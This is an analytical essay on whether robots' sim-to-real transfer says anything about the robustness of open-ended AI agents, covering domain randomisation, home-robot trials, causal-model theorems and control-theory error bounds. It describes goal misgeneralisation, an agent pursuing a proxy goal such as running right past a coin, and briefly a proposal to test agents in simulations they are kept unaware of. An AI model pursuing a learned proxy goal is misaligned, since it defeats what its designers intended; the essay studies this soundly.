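# Out-of-distribution robustness in smooth control tasks and what it says about robustness in general

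## What the question is and the terms it needs

Out-of-distribution robustness is a trained AI system's ability to keep working in situations that never or very rarely arose in its training. Some of the clearest successes come from robotics. Engineers train a walking robot's controller in a simulator and copy it unchanged onto the physical robot, which then copes with ground that the simulator could not represent. People disagree about how far such results bear on AI in general. The disagreement matters most for open-ended agents, which are systems whose tasks and situations nobody lists in advance. Today these agents are usually based on a language model.

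Two experiments show why the answer is not obvious. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues trained a four-legged robot only on simulated rigid ground, and it kept its balance on mud, snow and rubble. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles well but usually ran straight past the coin. Both systems stayed competent in new conditions, but only the robot still did what its designers wanted.

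### Training, and what changes afterwards

The rule by which such a system turns observations into actions is its policy, here nearly always a neural network. A reward is a number that the designers' scoring function gives to each step, for instance a high number for walking at the commanded speed. Reinforcement learning runs the policy many times and adjusts it to raise the expected total,

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

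where π is the policy, sₜ the state of the world at step t, aₜ the action, and γ a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward does its work during training. In both experiments the finished network then ran with fixed parameters, and nothing in it consulted the scoring function again.

In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use "context" to mean whatever determines one version of the environment, such as the seed that generates a game level or the friction in a simulated world. The training distribution is the probability distribution over contexts in training, and therefore over the situations they produce. Distribution shift occurs when these probabilities differ from those in deployment. A test situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it has zero or almost zero probability under the training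 distribution.

A shift can enter at several places. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split one step of interaction into five factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

In order, these cover the starting state s, the observation o from the sensors, the action a selected by the policy as implemented on its hardware, the physics that produces the next state s′, and the reward r. A new camera changes p(o | s), and icy ground changes p(s′ | s, a). Moving from a simulator to a physical robot changes the sensing, physics and starting states but, as Kirk and colleagues note, probably doesn't change the reward. Moving the coin changes only the starting state. The definition of success therefore stayed the same in both experiments.

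A claim of robustness therefore needs to specify the kind of shift. Wibowo and colleagues conclude that good performance under one kind of shift does not establish robustness to the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, ties every OOD guarantee to an assumption about what stays the same. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to each input stays the same. A guarantee that relies on this assumption does not apply under concept shift, where the right answers change.

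### Inside and outside the trained range

Interpolation means working at values inside the range that training covered, and extrapolation means working beyond it. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with a policy trained under varying friction and gravity. In each training run, one of the two lies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is plain interpolation. They call a test with both at 0.5 combinatorial interpolation, because it combines values that training covered only separately. A test with friction 0.2 is extrapolation.

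*Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (Bellegarda and Ijspeert, 2026) gives a concrete example of extrapolation. A quadruped trained on gaps of up to 0.55 metres crossed gaps of 0.8 metres in simulation and 0.7 metres on hardware. Five years earlier, Kirk and colleagues wrote that standard reinforcement learning gives no reason to expect correct behaviour at entirely unseen values, and that success there would need prior knowledge or strong built-in assumptions. The quadruped result is compatible with that claim because its controller has a good deal of structure built in by hand. The network sets the rhythm of coupled oscillators, one per leg, instead of commanding the joints directly.

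The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation becomes less useful when situations differ in many respects at once. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) counts a new point as interpolation only if it lies in the convex hull of the training data, meaning it is a weighted average of training points. By that stricter test, even friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 falls outside. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the paper cites a theorem that the chance of interpolation goes to zero as d grows unless the training set holds more than about 2^(d/2)/d points, which is roughly eleven trillion at d = 100. It reports a similar pattern for real images. When ImageNet photographs were described by 10 features of a trained network, 90 per cent of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images, but with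 30 features only 1 per cent did.

Image classifiers still work well on those test images, so being outside the hull is not by itself a sign of trouble. "Inside" and "outside" are informative when someone can name a few factors of variation, which are ways situations can differ, such as gap width. Nobody has such a list for an agent that reads e-mail and writes software, and it is often unclear what it would mean for a new request to lie 45 per cent beyond the training range.

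### Smooth control and the physical robot

In a smooth control task, states and actions are continuous, and small changes in the physics or the action cause small changes in the outcome. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which a function f can stretch the distance between two inputs:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖.

If L is 2, an error of 0.05 in the input moves the output by at most 0.1. Few robot tasks are smooth throughout. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) name contact as a key source of simulator error, because surfaces can stick, slip or separate, and simulators use simplified models of this behavior. They also list chaotic effects, in which tiny initial differences grow until prediction fails.

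Smooth tasks can still be hard. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) studies learners that copy an expert's recorded demonstrations and get no further practice. Small mistakes take these learners into states the demonstrations don't cover, where they make more mistakes. When actions are discrete, such as chess moves, these errors compound fairly mildly and a suitable training objective can sometimes stop the compounding, but that remedy is unattainable when actions are continuous. Reinforcement learning in a simulator is importantly different because the policy practises from the states its own mistakes produce.

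Robots also benefit from working in a closed loop. Each action depends on the latest observation, so the controller can correct an error soon after making it. Walking controllers usually run at about 50 to 200 cycles a second, according to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026). If a foot slides a centimetre on wet grass, the next observation includes the slip within a few hundredths of a second.

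Sim-to-real transfer means training a policy in simulation and then running it on a physical robot. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish two quantities that people often confuse. The reality gap is the mismatch between the simulated and the physical world. The performance gap is the difference in how well one policy π does in each, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. A small performance gap doesn't guarantee a good policy, because a robot that falls over at once in both worlds has a gap of zero. A policy can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap. A common way to achieve this is domain randomisation, which means training across many simulated worlds with randomly chosen physics or appearance.

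A policy can fail when conditions differ from those it was trained on. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), a policy trained on flat ground without any randomisation fell in nine of ten trials on an incline, while one trained on randomised slopes in simulation could handle uneven terrain.

### Skill and goal

Describing the coin experiment requires two notions of robustness. A system has capability robustness if it continues to act competently in new situations, whatever goal it pursues, and goal robustness if it continues to pursue the intended goal in those situations. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system whose behaviour looked right in training has capability robustness but not goal robustness. In the coin experiment, "move right" was then a proxy goal, an unintended goal that earned the same or nearly the same reward as the intended one throughout training.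 Only a distinguishing situation, in which the two goals require different actions, could reveal it.

The online note *2-D Robustness* proposed this split. It argues that if a system's goal is wrong, more capability robustness makes things worse, and people might prefer a system that becomes hopelessly confused in new situations. It also says that neither quantity has an obvious measure.

Some researchers doubt that skill and goal can be cleanly separated. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, a post that defines both notions, treats a system's goal as whatever its behaviour appears to optimise. One reader replied that they expected performance to rise smoothly with computing power and data, with no sharp line between skill and goal. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* argued that anyone who assumes a clumsy planner is flawless will infer the wrong goal from its behaviour. The commenter still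 thought the distinction workable in practice, since people routinely tell incompetence from bad intent and can run further tests on a machine.

Langosco and colleagues use a statistical criterion to diagnose goal misgeneralisation. An agent meets it if reward is low in the new environment and the agent's behaviour there is more probable under a mixture of goal-directed agents than under a mixture of aimless policies. Computing those probabilities is feasible only in very small worlds. In larger ones, the distinction between goal-directed and aimless behaviour is usable to the extent that someone can name a plausible proxy goal and arrange a situation that tests for it.

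### What would count as evidence

Let H be the hypothesis that open-ended agents trained by methods like today's will keep pursuing the intended goal in new situations. Let E be the observation that a robot controller trained in simulation works in physical conditions it did not encounter in training. The question is how strongly E supports H, if at all. E supports H only if E is more likely when H is true than when H is false. The likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not-H), measures the strength of that support. Multiplying the prior odds on H by this ratio gives the posterior odds.

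Suppose, for illustration, that H starts at 0.5, that P(E | H) is 0.95 and that P(E | not-H) is 0.90. Then

P(H | E) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51.

The success was likely whether or not H is true, so it raises the probability of H by only about one percentage point. Raising it to 0.95 would take about 55 such successes, all independent of one another, and results from similar robots and training recipes are not independent. A failure would be more informative. It has probability 0.05 if H is true and 0.10 if H is false, so it would lower the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.33.

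The claim that robot results are uninformative about open-ended agents therefore means that the ratio is exactly 1. This is hard to establish because almost any common cause would move the ratio slightly away from 1. A ratio of 1.01 would refute the claim but wouldn't help anyone decide whether to trust an agent, so the size of the ratio matters more than whether it equals 1.

A general claim can connect the robot result to the agent. Let G be the claim that neural networks trained on varied conditions carry what they learned into unfamiliar ones, whatever the task, and suppose that E bears on H only through G. If P(E | G) is 0.95 and P(E | not-G) is 0.5, the robot result favours G by a ratio of 1.9. If G has probability 0.8 given H and 0.6 given not-H, the ratio for H is only 0.86 / 0.77, or about 1.12, so E supports H less strongly than it supports G. If E is equally likely whether or not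 G is true, or G is equally likely whether or not H is true, the ratio for H is exactly 1.

### Three views and five disputed points

On the generalisation view, robot transfer shows how learning itself generalises, and both links hold. On the task view, the transfer comes from properties of the task, namely smoothness, few factors of variation, and physical symmetries. A physical symmetry is a change, such as a rotation, that leaves the task the same or alters the right action in a known way. On this view, robots would transfer about as well even if G were false. On the skill view, something general may be going on, but it concerns skill and not goals, so G is about as probable whether H is true or false.

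These views disagree on five questions of fact. The first is whether transfer fails at contacts and other abrupt changes, as it should if smoothness explains it. The second is whether robots do much worse when engineers do not know what will vary or have no symmetry to exploit, as they should if few factors and symmetries explain the transfer. The third is whether a robot's goal carries over along with its motor skill when it has to follow ambiguous instructions. The fourth is whether varied training, which clearly helps skills, repairs goals as reliably. The generalisation view would be much better supported if it did. The fifth concerns the link to H, and is whether robustness in one domain predicts robustness in another, especially in language-model agents.

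## The view that robot transfer shows how learning generalises

On the generalisation view, neural networks trained on enough variety can handle situations absent from their training, and a robot that walks on snow after training on simulated rigid ground is one example. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, wrote that "Generalization is a Data Problem" in *Introducing Index*, which launched a large collection of training data. The roboticist Eric Jang gave the reasoning behind such statements in *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021), arguing that large amounts of diverse data matter more than "clever model biases", meaning assumptions that engineers build into a network's design. On this view, how far a model generalises depends on how fast engineers can feed varied data into a large enough network.

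Nothing in this account is specific to legs, friction or physics. If it is right, robots are just a convenient place to see G hold, where G is the general claim that would connect robot results to open-ended agents.

### How domain randomisation works

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) is an early, well-documented example of the method. In it, a robot arm had to push a puck to a randomly chosen spot on a table.

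They first chose 95 parameters to vary, including the mass of each segment of the arm, the damping of each joint, the puck's mass and friction, the height of the table, the delay between actions and the noise in the sensors. They then set a range for each parameter. The mass of each arm segment ranged from a quarter to four times its normal value, and joint damping from a fifth to twenty times its normal value. The puck weighed between 0.1 and 0.4 kilograms, and the table's height varied by only four centimetres.

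At the start of each simulated episode, which lasted about four seconds, the program drew a target and a set of physical values μ from the chosen distribution ρ. Most of these values stayed fixed until the episode ended, while the delay and the sensor noise changed at every step. Training adjusted a single policy π to raise its expected reward across all the worlds:

J(π) = E over μ ~ ρ of E[ Σ rₜ | π, μ ].

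The policy never received μ as an input. A second network, which estimated future rewards to guide training, did receive it, but only the policy had to run on the robot. After about 100 million simulated steps, or eight hours on a 100-core cluster, Peng and colleagues copied the policy onto a physical arm without further training.

One policy can succeed in many worlds in two ways. It can learn a cautious style of pushing that works tolerably at any friction, or it can infer the friction from the puck's movements and adjust. The second requires some record of the recent past, so Peng and colleagues compared networks with and without memory.

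| Policy | Success in randomised simulation | Success on the physical arm | Physical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal memory, randomised training | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight states and actions as extra input, randomised training | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| No memory, randomised training | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, no randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The effect of randomisation is clear even with so few trials. The benefit of memory is less certain, since the gap between 89 per cent success with memory and 67 per cent without it is only about one and a half standard errors. OpenAI overstated that benefit when it wrote in its announcement that networks without memory fail at this task, because the one trained with randomisation succeeded in two thirds of its physical trials.

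Peng and colleagues also retrained the policy with memory, holding one parameter fixed each time. Success on the physical arm fell from 89 per cent to 64 per cent with fixed segment masses, 48 per cent with fixed puck friction, 29 per cent with a fixed delay between actions, and 25 per cent without sensor noise. This is good evidence that variety in training causes transfer, because little else differed between the policies. The kind of variety also matters. Randomising ninety-odd other parameters did not make up for fixing an important one, so transfer depended partly on the researchers thinking to vary the delay.

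It is harder to judge how much the physical arm differed from the simulations used in training. The real puck weighed about 0.2 kilograms, well inside the simulated range. But the team had done little to calibrate the simulator, and the simulated and physical joints followed visibly different paths when given the same commands. The team also attached a packet of chips to the underside of the puck, which no simulation had included, and the policy still succeeded in 91 per cent of trials. The packet changed the puck's contact with the table in ways that nobody had modelled, but one of its main effects was to lower the friction, which training had varied fifty-fold.

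### Hands, legs and drones

Drawing on this and related work, OpenAI described three routes to general-purpose robots: training on huge fleets of physical machines, making simulators more realistic, and randomising simulators so that policies generalise. It increasingly believed that randomisation would be "the most important part of the solution", followed by a small amount of self-calibration on the physical robot. Randomising the physics slowed training moderately, by a factor of about three.

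Results over the next few years supported much of this. In 2018 OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand in randomised simulations to turn a block to a requested orientation. In 2019 the same hand manipulated a Rubik's cube, after training in simulations whose ranges of randomisation widened automatically as the policy improved. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and the neural network had to turn them without dropping the cube. It failed on most attempts at the hardest scrambles. In 2020 Lee and colleagues took their quadruped onto mud and snow. In 2023 Kaufmann and colleagues flew a racing drone that beat human champions on a physical course. The drone is a less pure case of transfer, because the engineers used recordings of real flights to correct the simulator.

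A hand, a quadruped and a drone have very different dynamics, so one lucky match between a simulator and a machine can't explain all the successful transfers. But the successes are far from independent. Each team had a simulator that captured the main physics, each robot received feedback many times a second, and teams are more likely to publish a transfer that works than one that doesn't. The engineers also made no claims about what a robot would pursue in a new situation. Peng and colleagues gave the policy the target position as an input and concluded that the policy could adapt to unfamiliar dynamics.

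### Robots in homes they have never seen

Commercial humanoids now routinely use domain randomisation. The controller in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* has three layers. The slowest interprets the scene and the spoken or written request. The middle layer turns camera images, touch and joint positions into target positions for every joint, 200 times a second. The fastest, System 0, keeps the robot balanced and commands the motors 1,000 times a second. Figure trained System 0 entirely in simulation to imitate over 1,000 hours of human movement, using more than 200,000 parallel environments with extensive randomisation. System 0 then transferred directly to the physical robots and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure showed the complete system unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a continuous four-minute run of 61 actions, but gave no success rate.

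The layers did not generalise equally well. Balance transferred directly from simulation, but Helix 02 still needed data from a place before it could do a chore there. This is roughly what the task view would predict, because balance depends on physics, while a kitchen is full of things that physics simulators don't include.

Figure tried to remove the need for local data in its next model, Helix 2.5. It tested the model in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it had collected no training data. The company's chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced the test in September 2026 and called the ability to work in unseen places the "holy grail" of robotics. The Chinese technology outlets 极客公园, in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), and 爱范儿, in *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), described the test in detail.

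Helix 2.5's training gets its breadth from videos of people instead of simulated worlds. The model first learned from Index, a collection of videos in which paid contributors record everyday activities. Figure then adapted it to three chores using data gathered away from the test locations, so the test combined familiar chores with new rooms, furniture, toys, towels and bedding. Before the test, an AI model and then human reviewers checked that none of the test objects appeared in the data for the chores.

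Figure ran 140 trials of each chore and gave no credit for partial success. Tidying counted only if all 13 to 15 toys were in the basket at the end, and a trial failed if a person had to intervene even once for safety. According to 极客公园, the robot made the bed in 94 trials, folded all four towels in 87 and put away all the toys in 56. Overall, it succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent. A comparison model with the same hardware and chore data, but without the broad pretraining on Index, succeeded in about 9 per cent.

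This is better evidence for the generalisation view than the puck result, because Peng and colleagues could list 95 ways in which their worlds differed, and nobody has such a list for homes. The gap between 9 and 56 per cent is also far too large to be chance. It is less clear how much of the gap is due to generalisation, because pretraining may have made the robot better at these chores everywhere, including in homes where it had trained, and the 9 per cent model might have struggled in those homes too. 爱范儿 reported that Helix 2.5, with half as much chore data, did as well in 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had done at a single site where it had trained. This partly addresses the concern, although the two models also differ in other ways.

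How new the test was also depends on what was in Index. No test chore made up more than 1.90 per cent of the pretraining data. But contributors had uploaded over 16 million videos by the time Index launched, so even a small fraction of the collection could include many examples of a chore such as bed-making.

Two competitors were unimpressed. Tony Zhao of Sunday Robotics pointed to the failures and argued that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid robots, took the numbers as proof that this kind of imitation learning does not generalise at all, because a system that generalises works every time in a new place. Zhao's point is sound, but it concerns whether anyone should buy the robot, not whether its learning generalises. Ensslen's definition seems too strict to be useful. A robot that failed 44 per cent of the time both in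 its training kitchen and elsewhere would be seriously unreliable, but the failures would not show that it generalised badly.

Figure also claims to have found a scaling law, a regular relation between the amount of data and performance. It trained models on four amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest. With each doubling, the models' error in predicting the next action fell, and Figure forecast the last result from the first three with an error of 0.54 per cent of the total range. This supports the idea that more varied data brings steady gains. However, Figure measured prediction error, not completed chores, so the result does not show how much data would raise the completion rate from 56 to 90 per cent.

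### From robots to agents in general

Jim Fan, an AI researcher at Nvidia, has proposed the most ambitious version of the idea. His "Foundation Agent" would be one model that learns to act in many different worlds, much as a language model learns from many texts. Fan suggests that an agent that masters 10,000 diverse simulated realities "may well generalize" to the physical world, which is "simply the 10,001st reality". He was describing a research programme and what he expected from it, not reporting a result.

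The image rests on a statistical assumption. Suppose engineers test a finished agent in 1,000 new worlds from the random generator that produced its training worlds, and it succeeds in all of them. If p is the chance of failure in a world from that generator, the probability of a perfect score is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 0.003. The engineers could then be fairly confident that the agent would succeed in another world from that generator. But the physical world did not come from a generator, so Fan has to make the looser assumption that reality resembles the training worlds in every respect that affects the agent's success.

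In Peng and colleagues' results, the physical arm behaved like one more simulated world for the policy with memory, which succeeded 89 per cent of the time on the arm and 91 per cent in simulation. The policy trained without randomisation had no successes on the arm, although it succeeded 51 per cent of the time in simulation. Whether reality behaves like another simulated world thus depends on the policy as well as on the simulated worlds.

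Jang recommends that engineers train a network on many related problems and then ask it for the solution they want, rather than search directly for the best solution to one problem. Domain randomisation fits this wider recipe because the trained policy infers which world it is in when it runs. The request can be in ordinary language. Jang's *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization* (2021) suggests that language models may already have captured the structure of generalisation, so engineers could "bolt" it onto robots.

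Unlike the robot engineers, Jang extended the argument to goals. A reader of the essay had objected that getting a large model to do what people really want was still an unsolved problem. Jang replied that engineers could run a model, label each stretch of behaviour afterwards with the objective it had achieved, train on many such pairs, and then ask for the objective they want. Jang called ideas of this sort "borderline-naive" and thought they deserved to be taken more seriously. Jang offered no experiment, and the method leaves open what a model will learn from the labels. In Langosco and colleagues' game, the coin always lay at the right-hand end, so a person could correctly label every successful run "collected the coin". A network trained on those labels could still learn that the phrase means "run to the right".

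Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI alignment (making an AI system's goals agree with what people intend), has proposed a different use for simulated worlds. Researchers would raise agents in simulations that the agents take for reality, observe which designs produce agents that care about others, and then use a successful design to train a new agent outside. Only the design would transfer, and Cannell explicitly rules out training a large agent in simulation and deploying it in reality. Cannell compares such a design to the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which researchers have used for news articles, games and video without inventing a new architecture for each. Cannell's other example is human beings, whose genome has hardly changed in 2,000 years. Love and altruism work about as well as they did then, despite enormous changes in how people live.

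Critics have replied that a sound design still has to be implemented correctly the first time it matters. They add that if the simulated agents are much weaker than the eventual one, their good behaviour may not last as abilities grow, and if they are equally strong, keeping them contained and unaware of the test is itself a hard problem. Robot transfer does little to settle this dispute. It shows that a trained skill can keep working in a new environment, whereas Cannell's argument depends on a design producing the same values each time someone trains an agent with it.

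### A theorem about robust agents

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) provides the best theoretical support for the generalisation view. It proves that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. A causal model specifies which variables influence which, and how strongly, so it predicts what happens when someone intervenes. For example, it can link a falling barometer to rain, as a model of correlations can, but it also implies that pushing the needle down by hand will not bring rain.

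In the theorem's setting, an agent observes part of its environment and makes one decision, which earns a utility U. Its regret δ is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy π*:

δ = E[U | π*] − E[U | π].

The shifts are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable's value regardless of the values of other variables, for instance by fixing it or moving it by a set amount. If we know which policy the agent would use under each shift, and every policy is optimal, we can reconstruct the causal graph, and all its probabilities, for the variables that influence U. If the policies have regret of at most δ, the reconstruction is approximate. It may miss very weak causal links, and each probability is off by at most γ(δ), a bound that is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small.

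A small example shows how an agent's decisions can reveal a probability. A forecaster guesses whether it will rain, scoring 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. Rain normally has probability 0.2, so the best guess is "dry". Suppose that with probability q someone forces it to rain, and that the forecaster knows q. The chance of rain is then q + 0.2(1 − q), which passes one half at q = 0.375. An optimal forecaster switches its guess at that point, and an observer who sees only the switching point can calculate the original 0.2 from it. Richens and Everitt use the same method in their proof, finding the mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes.

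Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies under such shifts. Together, the two results offer a reason why robustness in one setting might bring robustness in another, which the generalisation view otherwise lacks. They suggest that an agent with a causal model could in principle solve many problems it never trained on, but they label this speculative.

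The theorem's assumptions limit it to tasks in which the decision does not alter the parts of the environment that determine the utility. Forecasting is such a task, but ordinary robot control is not, because a robot's action changes the state it faces next. A later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, addresses that case and is cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026).

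The theorem also requires the agent to have low regret under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables. A policy that works on one physical arm, or in 56 per cent of trials in 30 homes, has not met that condition. Because the theorem assumes robustness and derives a causal model from it, it does not guarantee that training on varied data will produce robustness.

The assumption that matters most for open-ended agents is that the objective is fixed. Richens and Everitt take the utility function as known and exclude shifts that change it, so their theorem does not address which objective an agent has learned in training. Suppose training rewarded a forecaster for predicting rain, but it learned to predict the barometer reading because the two always agreed. It could have low regret for that proxy goal under every shift in the set. The theorem would then guarantee that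 it had an accurate causal model of whatever moves the barometer, but its rain forecasts would still be wrong whenever someone tampered with the instrument.

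## The view that the task, not the learner, explains the transfer

Control engineers have an explanation of robot transfer that doesn't involve learning. If the physics is smooth and a controller keeps adjusting its actions to new observations, moderate errors in the simulator cause moderate errors in the motion, so almost any competent controller should tolerate them. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm without any information about the weather. On the task view, the same mechanism explains most of a neural network's success at walking on snow.

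If that is right, the robot results are weaker evidence than they look. The earlier illustration gave a ratio of about 1.12 in favour of H, the hypothesis about open-ended agents, but it assumed that transfer has a probability of only 0.5 if the general claim G is false. If feedback and smooth physics make transfer likely anyway, that probability might be 0.9. With the other numbers unchanged, the ratio falls to 0.94 / 0.93, or about 1.01.

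### How far a modelling error can spread

Once training ends and the policy is fixed, the physical world and the simulator each have a fixed rule that turns the current state into the next one, with the policy's response included. Let f be the physical rule and f̂ the simulator's. The one-step model error Δ is the largest distance between f(x) and f̂(x) at any state x. The closed-loop Lipschitz constant K is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states.

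Start both worlds in the same state, and let eₙ be the distance between them after n steps. After one step, e₁ is at most Δ. At each later step the old gap stretches by at most K, and the simulator adds a new error of at most Δ:

eₙ ≤ K eₙ₋₁ + Δ.

Applying this again and again gives

eₙ ≤ Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

Suppose the model's error is one centimetre per step and the controller acts 50 times a second. When K is below 1, feedback shrinks old errors. If K is 0.9, for example, the sum in brackets never exceeds 10, so the gap stays below ten centimetres however long the robot runs. If K is 1, the errors add up, and the bound reaches one metre after two seconds. When K is above 1, old errors may grow at every step. If K is 1.1, the bound after two seconds is more than a kilometre, which is too large to rule out any realistic failure.

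Reward follows the same pattern. If the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, the rewards in the two worlds differ by at most L eₙ after n steps. Multiplying by the discount γⁿ and summing over all steps bounds the performance gap:

|J_sim − J_real| ≤ γLΔ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK)), provided that γK < 1.

With L = 1, Δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 9 when K is 0.9 and 99 when K is 1. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, no policy can collect more than 100 in total, so a bound of 99 is nearly useless. Once K passes about 1.01, there is no bound.

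Both inequalities come from Asadi, Misra and Littman's *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which also proves them for environments with randomness. They state the first for a fixed sequence of actions, but it also holds for a fixed policy once the policy is part of the rule. They state the second only for K below one half, although the algebra needs only γK < 1. They also give a linear example in which the errors equal the bounds, so tighter bounds would need extra assumptions.

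K can be the smaller of the two worlds' constants, but stability in the simulator alone may not be enough, because Δ has to cover every state the physical robot reaches. If the robot is unstable, it can reach states where the simulator is badly wrong.

### A controller with one number in it

A small example shows how loss grows with the mismatch. Let the state x be a single number that the controller should keep near zero, with

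x′ = ax + u and u = −0.9x,

where x′ is the next state and u the action. The designer believes that a = 1.2, in which case x would grow by a fifth at every step without control. For that value of a, the rule u = −0.9x is the best possible one if each step costs x² plus about 0.52u².

Substituting u gives x′ = (a − 0.9)x, so K is the absolute value of a − 0.9. If x starts at 1 and K is below 1, the squared states sum to 1 / (1 − K²).

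| True value of a | K | Summed squared state |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (as designed) | 0.3 | 1.10 |
| 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.96 |
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 5.26 |
| 1.9 | 1.0 | grows without limit |

At a = 1.4 an uncontrolled state would grow twice as fast as the designer expected, yet the loss rises by only about a fifth. At 1.8 the loss is nearly five times its original value. At 1.9 the state stays at 1 forever, and above that it grows without limit. The controller has no memory and cannot estimate a, so it would be a mistake to conclude from its success at a = 1.4 that it had learned something general.

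Domain randomisation has a counterpart here too. Suppose the designer knows only that a lies between 1.2 and 2.2, and picks u = −1.7x. K then never exceeds 0.5, and the summed squared state never exceeds 1.33. The controller uses a fixed response suited to the middle of the range, without identifying a. Peng and colleagues' randomised policy without memory may have worked in much the same way.

However, K depends on the controller as well as the physics. With a = 1.2, the rule u = −0.1x gives K = 1.1, and the state grows without bound even though the designer's model is perfect. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained without randomisation never succeeded on the physical arm, although the arm and its smooth physics were the same as for the policy trained with randomisation. Smooth physics can make a low K possible, but an engineer or a training process still has to find a controller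 that achieves it.

Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, include the policy in the bound. For a policy without randomness, they take the next state's sensitivity to the present state and add its sensitivity to the action multiplied by the policy's own sensitivity. In the example this gives 1.2 + 1 × 0.9 = 2.1, while the true K is 0.3. Feedback works by making the action cancel the growth, and a sum of worst cases can't capture that cancellation, so a controller can be much more robust than the formula suggests.

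Fan and Ramadge also explain why the smooth picture can fail. Near the edge of stability, a small push to a robot's leg can decide whether it walks on or falls, and a fall brings penalties at every later step. The value of a state then jumps even if the physics is gentle. Where the model's constant is slightly above 1, they can prove only that a policy which works in the real system also works in the model, but anyone who trains in simulation needs the converse. Contacts and chaos can push K far above 1, so they are the obvious places to test the task view.

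### What classical control theory guarantees

Control theorists measured this kind of tolerance decades before anyone trained a robot in a randomised simulator. Their standard case is the linear-quadratic (LQ) regulator. The system is linear, dx/dt = Ax + Bu, and the designer chooses the actions that minimise

∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt,

where the matrices Q and R set the price of deviations and of effort. The solution multiplies the measured state by a fixed matrix, so the rule u = −0.9x is a one-dimensional relative of it.

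Engineers describe a controller's robustness with two margins. The gain margin is how much too weak or too strong the response can be before the system becomes unstable. The phase margin is how far the response can lag before that happens, measured as an angle, where 360 degrees is a full oscillation. Safonov and Athans (1977), in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, showed that LQ regulators with several inputs tolerate a variety of large changes in the system's dynamics, including some nonlinear ones that vary over time. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, give the figures. Each input's gain can fall by up to half or rise by any amount, even if all the inputs change at once. Alternatively, each input can shift in phase by up to 60 degrees. For a motion that repeats twice a second, a 60-degree lag is a delay of about 83 milliseconds.

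This is good evidence for the task view, because the engineer optimised these regulators for a single model, without exposing them to varied conditions, and the solution was still tolerant. The tolerance is somewhat smaller for controllers that act in discrete steps. In the example with a = 1.2, the system stays stable if the action is between about 0.22 and 2.44 times its intended strength, whereas a continuous LQ regulator has no upper limit.

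The guarantee also assumes that the controller measures the whole state, which robots seldom do. For example, a camera doesn't show the friction under a puck. Engineers usually add a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy measurements and a model of the system, and call the combination an LQG controller. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that these controllers have no guaranteed margins.

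Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one input and one noisy measurement. Let m be the actuator's true strength divided by the strength in the model, so that m = 1 means the model is correct. The system can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df), with d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q),

where σ is the assumed intensity of the disturbances and q is the penalty on deviations. Both d and f are larger than 4, so an actuator that is 6.25 per cent too strong always makes the system unstable. With σ = q = 60, d and f are both 10, and the limit is 1 per cent. As σ and q grow, the limit shrinks towards zero, and a similar condition restricts how weak the actuator can be.

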